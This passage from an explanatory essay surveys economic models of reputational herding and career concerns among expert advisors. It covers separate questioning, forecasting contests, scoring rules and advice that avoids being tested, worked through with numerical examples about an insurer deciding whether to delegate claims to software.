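If herding protects a fragile reputation, advisors with strong reputations should herd less. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) presents a model that predicts this, unlike previous research. In the model, these advisors trust their own signals more, and their reputation protects them if things turn out badly.

The running example shows both effects. If the market thinks an advisor is 90% likely to be able, her signals are right 86% of the time, so she can be honest at any prior up to 86%, including the insurer's 80%. One wrong call would lower the market's estimate of the probability that she is able from 90% to 64%, whereas it would lower the estimate for the actuary from 50% to 17%.

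Yan's model also predicts more herding when experts have highly correlated information. This prediction helps to distinguish reputational herding from learning. If other people have seen the same evidence as you, you learn little from their choices, so you have less reason to copy them to learn but more reason to copy them to avoid being wrong alone. AI systems trained on much the same data would have correlated information, so the prediction would apply to them if reputation affects them at all.

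Yan tests the theory on sell-side stock analysts, who work for brokerages and publish forecasts and recommendations on shares. Some win performance awards, which suddenly raise their reputation. Yan compares how winners' behaviour changed after the award with how it changed among runners-up of similar ability. An earlier version of the study, in Yan's dissertation, *Consequences of Winning*, reports that analysts herd less after their reputation rises. Yan considers the overall results consistent with reputational herding.

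The comparison with runners-up is a good way to hold ability constant, but an award may change more than an analyst's reputation, for example by making her overconfident. A study with a similar design, *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?*, compared analysts who took third place in Institutional Investor magazine's rankings with those who barely missed it. After the award, the third-place analysts were more optimistic in their forecasts and recommendations than the runners-up. So an analyst who departs from the consensus is not necessarily following her own evidence more closely.

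### Getting dissent into the open

The simplest remedy is to question the advisors separately. In a trade with a 60% prior, each of three advisors would then report her own signal, and the client's estimate could end up as low as 11% or as high as 95%. If the advisors instead answered in turn, hearing the earlier answers, the estimate would stay at 78% or 22% once the herd had formed. Separate questioning takes almost no effort with AI systems, because the client can ask each one without mentioning the other answers.

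Separate questioning also changes the effect of correlated evidence. An advisor who has not heard the others must guess what they have seen, and her own signal is her best evidence. In the example where two able advisors always see the same thing, two advisors questioned separately can be honest up to a prior of about 71%, slightly above the 70% limit when their signals are independent. If they spoke in turn, the same correlation would make the second advisor copy the first.

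At a prior of 80%, though, three advisors in separate rooms all say "delegate". By separating them, the client also loses the chance to have them challenge one another's reasoning, a benefit these models leave out.

If the advisors have to meet, the client can choose who speaks first. Many people would start with the most junior, so that nobody has to contradict a superior. Suppose a junior advisor is right 70% of the time and a senior one 86%, with independent signals and a prior of 60%. If the senior speaks first, the client's estimate moves to 90% or 20%, depending on the advice. Both are outside the range in which the junior can be honest, so the junior just agrees. If the junior speaks first, the estimate moves to 78% or 39%. The senior can be honest at either figure, so the client learns both signals.

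At a prior of 80%, it is better for the senior to speak first. The junior cannot be honest at 80%, so if he speaks first he says "delegate" whatever his signal, and the client learns only what the senior knows. If the senior speaks first and says "delegate", the junior agrees, and the client is no worse off than if the junior had gone first. But if she says "don't", the client's belief falls to 39%. It is then safe for the junior to report his own signal, which moves the belief to 60% or 22%. A rule that juniors always go first would therefore fail where the trade's opinion is strong. The order makes no difference if everyone in the room already knows what the senior thinks.

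The client could instead keep the advice secret from the people who will decide on the advisor's next job. They then can't hold a contrary recommendation against her, so if she cares even slightly about the client's results, she does best to tell the truth.

Keeping advice secret works only if the evaluator is an outsider. The insurer decides whether to rehire the consulting firm, and it already knows what the firm advised. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. If outsiders know that an insurer had only one advisor, they can guess her recommendation from what the insurer did. A panel makes it harder to tell what each member recommended, though after a success all of them may claim to have been in favour. Publishing the advice after the outcome is known would not help in these models, because the evaluator already waits for the outcome before judging.

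Secrecy also harms future clients, who learn less about which advisors are able. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, which describes two settings where future employers necessarily benefit from such information. Fama's hope that the market would settle up with people over their careers also depends on this information, since the market cannot reward a good recommendation that stays secret.

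## When dissent pays

The advisors in the last section copied one another because agreement made them look able. That result assumes that an advisor's reputation is worth the same however many able rivals she has, and that she knows no more about her own ability than the client does. It also assumes that she advises on a question only once, and that the client judges her record without comparing it with anyone else's. Economists have dropped each of these assumptions, and in each case an advisor can gain by moving away from the prior or the consensus, sometimes further than her evidence justifies.

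### Being the only able advisor

A client who already has one good actuary may pay little extra for another. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) apply this idea to a model of two experts who speak in turn. They assume that an expert is most valuable as the only able one. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, the later expert always opposes the earlier one. Otherwise, herding may result.

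The two managers from the last section show the trade-off. As before, able managers are right 90% of the time and always receive the same signal, and less able ones are right 50% of the time. The leader has bought the software and the follower's signal is unfavourable. If the market believes that both act on their signals, it will on average reach these conclusions:

| | Both are able | Only the follower is able |
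|---|---|---|
| Follower copies the leader | 33% | 17% |
| Follower contradicts him | 0% | 33% |

If she contradicts him, they cannot both be able, since able managers would have agreed. But she doubles her chance of being seen as the only able one. So she contradicts him if being the only able manager is worth more than about twice as much as being one of two. Her dissent is honest, because her signal was unfavourable.

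A larger premium can make the second manager contradict the leader even when she has received the same signal. With these figures, once the premium passes about six times, there is an equilibrium in which she opposes him whatever her signal. Matching signals would suggest that both managers are able, and she doesn't want the market to learn that. Her advice then adds no information, because anyone could have predicted it from his.

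Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying can occur without correlated signals, but they also proved that if signals are independent, a concern for relative reputation doesn't change the follower's behavior. What she says then reveals nothing about the leader's ability, so she can't change how able the leader seems, and she behaves as if she had no rival. Their proof doesn't cover a market where the advisor with the best reputation gets all the work.

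Yoon (2007), in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, gets a similar result from a pay contract, without any inference about ability. Two advisors each earn 1 if both are right and lose 1 if both are wrong. An advisor who is right alone earns more than 1, and one who is wrong alone loses more than 1. If the penalty for being wrong alone exceeds the reward for being right alone, the advisor who speaks second always copies the first.

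Suppose instead that the reward is 8 and the penalty is 2. If the follower's signal contradicts the leader's, she thinks each answer equally likely and gains by opposing him. If the signals match, her choice depends on how accurate they are. When each is right 60% of the time, she is 69% sure that both are right, but she expects 1.08 from opposing him and only 0.38 from agreeing. When each is right 70% of the time, she is 84% sure and does better by agreeing. With this reward and penalty, she opposes him whatever her own signal is if the signals' accuracy is below about 63%.

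Yoon suggests that advisors with a good reputation or an easy task will follow the consensus because they have more to lose than to gain by dissenting, while those with a poor reputation or a hard task will dissent. Yan's model predicts the opposite for reputation, because in that model a good reputation limits the damage from a mistake. Both arguments are coherent, so we need observations to determine the effect of a good reputation.

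### Advisors who know how good they are

The lone actuary in the earlier example worked in a profession that was 80% sure delegation would succeed. When she knew no more about her ability than the client did, she said "delegate" whatever her signal was. If experience has instead taught her that she is able, a contrary signal lowers her estimate to 31%, and she expects delegation to fail. If it has taught her that she is less able, she knows that her signal is no better than a coin toss, and her estimate stays at 80%.

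If each type simply said what she believed, only able advisors would ever say "don't delegate". Saying it would then prove ability, even if delegation went on to succeed, so less able advisors would start saying it too. In the most informative equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen find, they do so just often enough that it gains them no more than agreeing. With these figures that is 19% of the time, and the evaluator's ratings are as follows:

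| What she says | Reputation if delegating pays | Reputation if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Delegate" | 53% | 11% |
| "Don't delegate" | 35% | 83% |

An advisor who dissents and is wrong keeps a better reputation than one who agrees and is wrong. An able actuary whose signal contradicts the consensus expects a reputation of 68% if she reports it and 24% if she hides it.

The client, an insurer, also benefits. Its confidence falls to 51% after "don't delegate" and rises to 88% after "delegate". It needs 75% confidence to delegate, so it follows the advice in both cases. Its decision is worth about $410,000 on average, compared with $200,000 when the actuary always said "delegate", even though 42% of the warnings are bluffs by less able advisors.

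In the same equilibrium, able advisors can recommend what they don't believe. Suppose the profession is 95% sure that delegation will work. An able actuary with a contrary signal still thinks it 68% likely to work, but she advises against it because she expects a reputation of 60% if she dissents and 37% if she agrees. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove, for one form of evidence, that informative advice of this kind is possible however strong the prior, because the most able advisors are always confident enough to contradict it.

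When the answer is a number, the pressure on an advisor depends on whether the client takes it as her overall conclusion or as her raw evidence. In the earlier example, the trade expects savings of 10% and the evidence points to 20%. An able actuary, who can rely heavily on her evidence, might conclude 18%, and a less able one 12%. A client who takes the number as the actuary's overall conclusion will therefore see a large gap from 10% as a sign of ability, which tempts both actuaries to exaggerate the gap. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if the client takes the number as raw evidence, the actuary still shifts it toward 10%, though a more able actuary shifts it less.

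A rational client's errors again cancel out. In the 80% trade, an able advisor who says "delegate" is 97% sure, and a less able one is 80% sure. The client ends up 88% sure in both cases, which is too low when the advisor is able and too high when the advisor is less able.

Advisors who know their own ability don't always dissent. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Trueman with the first model of such advisors, in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994). In that model, stock analysts release earnings forecasts closer to prior expectations than their information justifies, and they also follow forecasts that other analysts have already announced. The weaker analysts do this to appear stronger. Whether a weak advisor tries to look strong by agreeing or by dissenting depends on what the client expects a strong advisor to say.

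Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, applies career concerns to the person who makes the decision. In her model, decision makers contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often, and some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. The insurer's head of operations might decide alone because a manager who needed no help looks more able than one who did. Advisers who care only about the outcome then have a reason to distort their advice, since they expect him to be biased against it. In an earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), Levy points out that these results don't require the manager and his advisers to compete for wages or a job.

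Advisors can also choose when to speak. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who privately knows how competent he is and decides when, if ever, to make a prediction. Any prediction lowers his reputation at first, and a late one lowers it more, while staying silent slowly raises it. Early predictions are more credible and informative than late ones. An advisor who cares about the near term may therefore do best to say nothing.

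Most of these results assume that the advisor cares about what the client thinks of her right after the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this a strong assumption when she knows her own ability, because she can then predict better than the client how her reputation will change. An able advisor can wait for the client to learn her ability from her record. A less able one who bluffs expects the client to discover this eventually, so bluffing might be less attractive than in the one-question model.

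### Newcomers and veterans

An advisor who returns to the same question year after year has earlier advice to defend. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who keeps adjusting an investment as information comes in and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information, but eventually he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments even when new information shows he should. Prendergast and Stole derive both results solely from what his choices reveal about his competence, without assuming that he likes or dislikes risk.

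Suppose a new consultant tells the insurer that software could save 18% of its costs, when her evidence justifies 15%. She gives her own evidence too much weight because she wants to look well informed, and a well-informed person would rely on it more. A year later, new data support an estimate of 10%. A large revision would suggest that her earlier evidence was poor, so she lowers her estimate only to 16% and calls the change fine-tuning. Her advice reacts too much to new evidence in the first year and too little in later years.

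In this model the manager makes the decision himself and the market never observes the state, so it can judge him only by his choices. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that when the market learns the outcome, there is also a pull toward the prior. Newcomers therefore seem most likely to be impetuous on questions that take years to settle, such as whether a company reorganised itself wisely.

Other economists expect age to have the opposite effect. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, Avery and Chevalier suggest that young managers play safe because they know little about their own ability, while older ones exaggerate because they have learned that they are good. The two predictions assume different settings, one in which advisors revisit a single question over time and one in which they learn about their own ability. Studies of economic forecasters and fund managers have tended to find that the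 older ones are bolder.

### Prizes for the most accurate forecast

Some advisors compete in open contests. The Wall Street Journal has run a forecasting survey twice a year and has typically rewarded the most accurate forecaster with a write-up. Readers remember the winner more easily than the size of anyone's error. People who pick the better of two chatbots' answers also run a small contest of this kind.

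A contest can create dissent out of nothing. Suppose ten advisors must say whether delegating will pay. None has any private evidence, the consensus that it will is right with probability 0.8, and those who turn out to be right share a prize of 1. An advisor who joins nine others in the consensus expects 0.8/10, or 0.08. If she dissents alone, she expects 0.2, because she will be right only a fifth of the time but will then keep the whole prize. So somebody dissents, and the remaining advisors reconsider:

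| Number who dissent | Each who agrees expects | Each who dissents expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | – |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.067 |

With one dissenter, an advisor who agrees with the consensus expects 0.089 and could raise that to 0.1 by joining the dissent. With two dissenters, nobody gains by switching, because a third dissenter would expect 0.067 and a dissenter who returned to the consensus would expect 0.089. So eight advisors say "delegate" and two say "don't".

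The two dissenters have the same information as the others. The split would be eight to two whether or not the software worked, so by Bayes' rule a client who understands the contest stays 80% sure of the majority view. If the trade were only 60% sure, four would dissent. A client from outside the trade could learn from the split how confident the trade was, but not whether it was right.

A client who treats the ten answers as independent evidence becomes far too confident. If he thinks each advisor is right 70% of the time, eight votes against two raise his confidence that delegation will succeed from 80% to 99.8%. Delegation still fails one time in five, and when it does, the two dissenters share the prize and look far-sighted, although any other pair could have taken the same position.

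Advisors with evidence of their own also dissent too much in a contest, but their dissent carries information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse a contest among a very large number of forecasters, each of whom combines a private signal with a shared prior. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. Write τ for the precision of the signal and ν for the precision of the prior, where a more precise source scatters less around the truth. The honest weight on the signal is τ/(τ + ν). In the contest's equilibrium the weight is

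C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

which is always larger. If signal and prior are equally precise, the honest weight is 50% and the contest weight is 62%. In the example of the software, where the trade expects a saving of 10% and the actuary's evidence points to 20%, she should forecast 15% and instead forecasts 16.2%. Weak evidence gets the largest boost in proportion: a signal that deserves a weight of 10% gets 28%.

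She exaggerates because moving slightly from her honest forecast, away from the prior, barely lowers her chance of being exactly right but immediately reduces the number of rivals with whom she would share the prize. Her chance of being right is highest at her honest forecast and changes little close to it, while her rivals cluster around the prior. When every rival exaggerates too, fewer of them forecast near the prior, and this limits how far each of them goes.

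A client who knows the rules can undo the exaggeration. On hearing 16.2%, he infers that the advisor's evidence pointed to 20% and arrives at the honest forecast of 15%. In the reputational model, he cannot fully recover her evidence because her message hides part of it. A client who takes contest forecasts at face value will find that the high ones are too high on average and the low ones too low.

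### Paying for accuracy instead of rank

A client can avoid both distortions, at least on paper, by paying for accuracy directly. A proper scoring rule pays an advisor according to the probability she stated and what then happened, and it does so in such a way that she expects most by stating her true probability. One such rule pays 1 minus the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If she believes b and states p, she expects

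1 − b(1 − p)² − (1 − b)p²

which is highest at p = b.

Under this rule the ten advisors without evidence would all state 80%, and each would expect pay of 0.84. An advisor who dissented by stating 0% would expect only 0.2. Her pay doesn't depend on what the others say, so she gains nothing by standing out. The rule also rewards advisors for reporting evidence against the consensus. The actuary whose evidence has lowered her estimate to 63% expects 0.77 from saying so and 0.74 from repeating the trade's 80%. Ottaviani and Sørensen reach the same conclusion for forecasts of a quantity: if the market judges a forecaster only by the size of her error, she reports honestly.

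They add that the market must commit to this in advance, and such a promise is hard to keep. When the actuary says 63%, she reveals that her signal contradicted the prior, and by the earlier arithmetic such an advisor has a 34% chance of being able. A client choosing his next advisor wants to use that fact. She will still hide her signal unless the scoring rule pays her more than she would lose in future work.

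The rule also stops working if the client ranks advisors by their scores, for example by rehiring only the highest scorer of ten. If the other nine state an 80% chance that delegation will work, the tenth can state 81% and get the top score whenever it does, which she expects 80% of the time. If she honestly stated 80%, she would tie with the others and have a one-in-ten chance of being rehired. A published league table of well-designed accuracy scores can therefore produce the same exaggeration as a prize for the best guess.

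### Whether bold advice is aggressive advice

In these models, advisors are bold when they depart from what people already believe, so rewarding boldness need not push clients toward risk. Where the trade is 80% sure that delegating pays, the able actuary shows her ability by urging the insurer to wait, and the less able one bluffs by issuing warnings. Where the trade is only 20% sure, both urge the insurer to delegate, for the same reasons. In the contest, the two dissenters among the ten are the cautious ones. If a government asked ten advisors whether to race a rival, and most of the profession favoured racing, the advisors who wanted to make a name for themselves would argue for restraint.

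That caution may not be sound. Delegation would have worked in about half the cases where the actuary warned against it in the 80% trade, and in 80% of such cases in the contest without evidence.

Advice about amounts is a partial exception. On a yes-or-no question, an advisor can stand out only by taking the other side, but on a scale she can also go further than the consensus. If everyone recommends automating half of all claims, she can propose a tenth or nine tenths. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, her evidence determines which direction she takes. An actuary whose evidence points to no savings forecasts 3.8% when her honest forecast would be 5%, and one with favourable evidence forecasts too high. Rewards for standing out would then produce more extreme enthusiasts as well as more extreme sceptics, even in a trade that was already enthusiastic.

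### How a wish to differ can start a herd

A desire to disagree can make people agree more. Heinsalu (2019), in *Herding driven by the desire to differ*, starts with the informational cascade model of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani and colleagues and adds a penalty that grows with the share of earlier people who made the same choice. Drivers choosing a road and firms choosing a market face such a penalty, and advisors who dislike sounding like everyone else might too.

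Suppose "go ahead" and "don't" are at first equally likely to be correct. Half the advisors have strong evidence, which is right 90% of the time, and half have weak evidence, which is right 70% of the time. No advisor can see how strong another's evidence is. The first advisor says "go ahead", and the second has weak evidence against it. If the second cares only about being right, she agrees, because she still puts the chance that "go ahead" is correct at 63%. Her agreement adds little evidence, since even advisors with weak contrary evidence agree. A third advisor with strong contrary evidence puts the chance at 43% and says "don't".

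Now suppose being right is worth 1 and an advisor loses 0.27 by agreeing with everyone before her. A second advisor with weak contrary evidence expects 0.36 from agreeing and 0.37 from dissenting, so she dissents. Because she agrees only when her own evidence supports the first recommendation, two matching recommendations raise confidence in them to 94%. A third advisor with strong contrary evidence still sees a 64% chance that they are right. She expects 0.37 from agreeing and 0.36 from dissenting, so she agrees despite the penalty, as does everyone after her. The first two recommendations match 68% of the time, and whenever they do, the herd has formed by the third advisor. Without the wish to differ, the third advisor would still have acted on strong contrary evidence.

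In this example the effect appears only if the cost lies between about 0.26 and 0.28. Heinsalu gives conditions for the effect and reports that the added herding can be close to certain for some values. Heinsalu also cites earlier work in which moderate costs of this kind reduce herding in the long run and improve learning, while very high ones make people alternate between the two answers regardless of their evidence. Conversely, Heinsalu shows that a wish to conform can reduce herding. Agreement that costs nothing carries less information, so later advisors are freer to act on their own evidence.

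## Cautious advice, risky advice and results that nobody sees

In most of the models so far, the evaluator finds out who was right. But if the insurer keeps its human claims handlers, nobody learns whether the software would have settled claims well. An advisor who recommended the software may be blamed if the launch fails, while the advice to wait is never tested.

### Advice that prevents its own test

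*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models advisors whose recommendations change how much the public later learns. If an advisor talks an investor out of funding a start-up and nobody else funds it, the investor never discovers whether it would have made money. A film critic who admires the work of an unknown director may still write a negative review, because readers who skip the film cannot disagree with the review.

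Suppose the trade is 45% confident that delegating pays, and the insurer delegates whenever it thinks success more likely than not. The actuary, whose signals are right 70% of the time, has evidence in favour, which raises her own estimate to 66%. If the insurer takes her at her word, she expects these reputations:

| What she says | If the insurer always learns the outcome | If it learns the outcome only by delegating |
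|---|---|---|
| "Delegate" (the truth about her signal) | 48% | 48% |
| "Wait" | 33% | 52% |

In the right-hand column, she says "wait" because it gives her 52%. A signal against delegating fits what the trade already believes, and no result arrives to correct that impression. An insurer that understands this ignores her advice, leaves its estimate at 45% and keeps its claims handlers. It never learns what it missed, but if delegating would either earn or lose it $1 million, acting on her evidence would have been worth about $310,000 on average.

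When the insurer learns the outcome only by delegating, Camara and Dupuis's formulas imply that this actuary can be honest only at priors of 50–70%, instead of 30–70%. She can no longer honestly report evidence for a project that people doubt, though she can still report evidence against one that they like. They call this a barrier to entry, because products from unknown firms need a favourable report most and are least likely to get an honest one. The barrier also appears when public information improves gradually as opinion of the product rises.

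Holmström argued that managers who worry about their careers pass up risky projects. A firm might hire consultants to correct for this, but Camara and Dupuis point out that consultants also worry about their careers.

A second advisor can make honest advice easier or harder. Suppose one warning alone would stop the insurer from delegating, but one warning and one endorsement would not. An advisor with favourable evidence expects her rival to have favourable evidence too, so she expects the insurer to try the software whatever she says, and she gains less by hiding her evidence. If one warning alone would not have stopped the insurer, a rival makes honest advice harder, because two warnings together might.

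### How strong the evidence must be

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, work out how confident an advisor must be before she recommends a risky option. In their model the client always follows safe advice. It follows risky advice with a probability that rises with the advisor's reputation, and her reputation changes only if the client tries the risky option. She compares what she would gain by being right with what she would lose by being wrong, and recommends the risky option only if her confidence in it is at least

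cutoff = loss / (gain + loss + bonus)

Here "gain" is how much she values the reputation a success would add, "loss" is how much she values the reputation a failure would take away, and "bonus" is any payment the client promises for a success. In the earlier worked example, the gain was 14 points and the loss was 33, so without a bonus she needs 70% confidence. An insurer that would profit from any project with a better than even chance of success therefore never hears about those with a chance between 50% and 70%.

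A bonus worth 8 points of reputation to the advisor lowers the cutoff to 60%, and one worth 19 points lowers it to 50%. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that for any share of risky recommendations the client might want, exactly one size of bonus produces it. Without a bonus, stronger career concerns don't change the cutoff, because they increase the gain and the loss in the same proportion. With the 8-point bonus, doubling the importance of her career raises the cutoff from 60% to 65%, because the bonus matters less by comparison.

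The formula does not include the probability that the client follows her advice. If a committee vetoes half of all risky proposals, the advisor makes the same proposals as before, because a veto neither helps nor hurts her. But the committee halves the number of risky proposals that get tried, so it takes longer to learn who gives good advice.

The rule takes the gain and the loss as given. But an evaluator who knew the advisor's cutoff would know that she was barely confident in some of her recommendations, and he should take that into account when he interprets a success or a failure.

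### The career-value gap

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, include this inference. Their project is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the advisor sees a signal between 0 and 1, where higher means more promising. She recommends the project if her signal is at least z. The career-value gap K is the reputation value of recommending the safe option minus the expected reputation value of recommending the risky one, for an advisor whose signal is exactly z:

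K = γ ρ(1 − ρ)(h − l) b z(1 − z) / (1 − b²z²)

- γ is how much the advisor would value going from certainly less able to certainly able.
- ρ is her reputation before she gives the advice.
- h and l measure how informative the signals of able and less able advisors are. Zero means useless, and values near 1 mean that the best signals are almost conclusive.
- b is the average of h and l, weighted by reputation: ρh + (1 − ρ)l.
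- z is the cutoff. Since all signals are equally common overall, it is also the share of cases in which she recommends the safe option.

If ρ = 0.5, h = 0.8, l = 0.2 and z = 0.5, then b = 0.5. The most favourable signal would justify 90% confidence if the advisor were known to be able and 60% if the advisor were known to be less able. With γ = 1, the numerator is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.01875 and the denominator is 0.9375, so K = 0.02.

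We get the same figure by considering one advisor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. She thinks the project is 50% likely to succeed. By Bayes' rule, her reputation rises to 56% after a success and falls to 40% after a failure, so she expects it to be 48% if she recommends the project. The safe option keeps it at 50%, so the gap is two points.

Reputation averages out across all advisors who recommend the project. Their projects succeed 62.5% of the time, and an advisor's reputation is 56 after a success and 40 after a failure, which gives an average of 50. The evaluator cannot see each advisor's confidence, so he judges them all by the average. The advisor at the cutoff is less confident than that, so she expects her reputation to fall. The gap disappears if she always or never recommends the project, or if able advisors' signals are no better than anyone else's.

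### Paying advisors when the project fails

In their numerical example, Lukyanov and colleagues give the advisor a small stake in the result. With γ set at $100,000, she earns $40,000 if the project succeeds and loses $40,000 if it fails, while the organisation gains or loses $1 million. Without career concerns, she would recommend every project with a better than even chance of success, as the organisation wants. But the gap of two points is worth $2,000 to her, so she recommends a project only once she is 52.5% confident it will succeed. This distortion is mild, though a larger γ would increase it.

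Lukyanov and colleagues show that the organisation can correct this more cheaply by paying the advisor after a failure than by paying her a bonus for success, as in the previous model. To bring the cutoff down to 50%, the organisation must make recommending the project worth $2,000 more to an advisor who thinks it 50% likely to succeed. It could do this by paying $4,000 either after a success or after a failure. But it has to make the same offer to every advisor who recommends a project, and 62.5% of recommended projects succeed. It would make the failure payment on only the other 37.5%, so that payment costs 40% less than the success bonus.

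The comparison holds however advisors' confidence is distributed, because those who recommend a project are always more confident on average than the least confident among them. It also holds if the advisor doesn't dislike risk. The payment doesn't make failure attractive, because she still loses her $40,000 stake and some of her reputation. A guarantee of continued employment would have the same effect as the payment, and so would judging recommendations by whether they were reasonable at the time.

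The best contract leaves some of the caution in place. Projects with a 50% chance of success break even, so the organisation saves on payments and loses almost nothing by missing projects just above 50%. In the example, it pays about $2,800 after a failure and accepts a cutoff of 50.8%. Some firms could not defend paying people after failures. Lukyanov and colleagues find that a firm with a limit on such payments should pay up to the limit and make up the rest with a success bonus, and that its advice will then be somewhat more cautious.

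An organisation can also review projects before launch and keep its vetoes confidential. Outsiders then cannot tell a vetoed proposal from a recommendation to wait, so a bad proposal harms the advisor less. A public veto does not protect her, because outsiders learn as much about her from it as from a failed launch. Secrecy has only a limited advantage, however. In the example, once a confidential review catches about 5% of bad projects, the advisor needs no further encouragement to take risks.

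All of this assumes that the advisor doesn't know her own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Chen in which managers do know theirs, and the distortion can turn into too much risk-taking. The cost advantage also depends on a fixed basic salary. If the employer could cut that salary to offset any extra payment, both contracts might be equally expensive.

How much a failure hurts the advisor's reputation also depends on whom the evaluator blames for it. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who must certify a project before the client can start it. Success then depends on both the expert's judgment and the client's effort. With the accuracies from the running example and a starting reputation of 50%, a success raises the expert's reputation to 64% however hard the client worked. A failure lowers it to 42% if the client's effort was so poor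 that even a good project had only a 50% chance of success, but to 17% if the client did everything possible, because the evaluator can then blame only the expert's judgment.

Making advice easier to carry out can therefore reduce how much of it experts give. Clients work harder, so failures reveal more about the expert, and an expert who dislikes uncertainty about her future income may withhold her certificates permanently. Clients then gain nothing from the easier implementation, and nobody learns whether the expert was any good. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen, but they don't claim that it usually does. In their model, a cut in the fixed cost of starting a project never has this effect. If occasional reports from the expert's other work become public, people eventually learn how able she is, although clients can still lose from the delay.

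### Advice too simple to test

An advisor can also avoid a test by recommending action in very general terms. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, considers an expert who doesn't know whether he is competent and can say "do it" or "do it only if a certain condition holds". The condition predicts success only if he is competent. The motivating case is public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public didn't know which conditions should matter.

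Suppose a consultant can tell the insurer either "delegate" or "delegate if an audit finds your records complete". "Delegate" is right half the time, whether or not he is competent. As in the running example, the conditional advice is right 90% of the time if he is competent and 50% if he isn't. When the two are equally likely, it is right 70% of the time overall, and his reputation rises to 64% if it is right and falls to 17% if it is wrong. After "delegate", his reputation stays at 50% even if the project collapses, because the insurer doesn't know it should have checked its records and so can't blame him for not mentioning this.

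An advisor who values every point of reputation equally gives the conditional advice, because his reputation will stay the same on average and his client will do better. He gives the simple advice only if he would lose more from a fall in reputation than he would gain from an equal rise. For example, suppose his career value is proportional to the square root of his reputation, as Davies does for illustration. He then gives the simple advice if the top career value is more than about 8.6 times what he gains by getting this one decision right.

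*Paying for Failure* does not need that shape. Its advisor leans toward safety even though she values all points equally, because she privately knows when her confidence is below average. Davies's consultant and the expert who certifies projects have no such private doubt, so in those two models only the dislike of an uncertain reputation holds back advice.

Fear of dismissal has a much stronger effect. Suppose the insurer replaces the consultant if his reputation falls below 50%. He is certain to keep his job if he gives the simple advice, but has only a 70% chance if he gives the conditional advice. So he gives the simple advice whenever the job is worth more to him than two thirds of the value he puts on a correct decision. Davies identifies two ways to remove the risk. The insurer could promise to keep him even after a failure, or make clear that it won't rehire him even after a success.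 Either way, it gives up using his record to choose its next advisor.

### Whether a good reputation makes advisors cautious

The main result of *Reputational Conservatism* is that the cutoff rises with reputation if the loss from a failure also grows relative to the gain from a success. In the running example, an advisor with a reputation of 90% gains 4 points from a success and loses 26 from a failure. Both amounts are smaller than for an advisor at 50%, but the gain shrinks more, so the cutoff rises from 70% to 86%. Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that senior advisors recommend risky options less often and succeed more often when they do. They do not test this empirically.

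This seems to conflict with Yan's finding that analysts herd less after their reputation rises, but the two rest on different assumptions. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, the same evidence justifies the same confidence whatever the advisor's reputation, whereas Yan's advisors trust their own signals more when their reputation is good. In the running example, at a prior of 50%, a better reputation raises an advisor's confidence after a favourable signal by as much as it raises her cutoff. The signal makes an advisor with a reputation of 90% just confident enough to meet her cutoff of 86%, and one with a reputation of 50% just confident enough to meet hers of 70%.

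The results also depend on how an advisor's rewards change with her reputation. Suppose a client keeps any advisor whose reputation is at least 50%. An advisor at 90% would keep the client after a failure, because her reputation would fall only to 64%, but an advisor at 50% would lose the client. A high reputation then protects an advisor, as in Yan's model, and the advisor with the middling reputation is the cautious one. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge that their result reverses if successes become more rewarding at high reputations. Their appendix tries to derive the condition their result needs from normally distributed signals, but in the derivation a higher starting reputation leads to a lower reputation after a failure. This contradicts Bayes' rule, so the condition is better treated as an assumption.

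The two findings also concern different behaviour. A stock analyst's forecast can always be checked against actual earnings, so no choice of forecast lets her avoid being tested. As an advisor's reputation grows, she could well depart from the consensus more often and still recommend fewer untried projects.

Camara and Dupuis give another reason for advisors with good reputations to be cautious, which is that clients listen to them. Suppose an insurer would earn $3 million from successful delegation and lose $1 million from a failure, so that it delegates at any confidence above 25%. The prior is 40%. If an advisor who is right 65% of the time says "wait", the insurer's confidence drops to 26% and it delegates anyway. She reports her signal honestly only because the insurer will delegate, and see whether she was right, whatever she says. An honest "wait" from an advisor who is right 70% of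 the time would lower the insurer's confidence to 22%, and it wouldn't delegate. She could therefore avoid being tested by saying "wait", so the insurer can't believe her warning. Camara and Dupuis find this effect only where the prior is below 50% and clients act on less than 50% confidence.

### When adoption is the default

None of these papers models the delegation of work to AI or a race between governments, so what follows is an inference from their mechanism. In each case, an advisor concerned about reputation has a reason to make whichever recommendation is less likely to be tested. In the earlier examples, this was usually the cautious recommendation, because the software ran only if somebody recommended it.

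Now suppose that most of the insurer's competitors already let software settle claims. If the insurer waits, its managers can compare its costs with its competitors' at the end of the year, and the advisor who told it to wait must explain the difference. If it delegates, the harm may be many small errors spread over thousands of customers, or claims handlers may slowly lose the skill to notice such errors. By the time anyone connects this harm with the advice, the insurer will have long since decided whether to rehire the advisor.

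Swapping the labels in Camara and Dupuis's model shows the effect. The table gives the priors at which an advisor who is right 70% of the time can be honest, for a client that delegates whenever it thinks success more likely than not:

| When the client learns who was right | Prior that delegating pays |
|---|---|
| Always | 30% to 70% |
| Only if it delegates | 50% to 70% |
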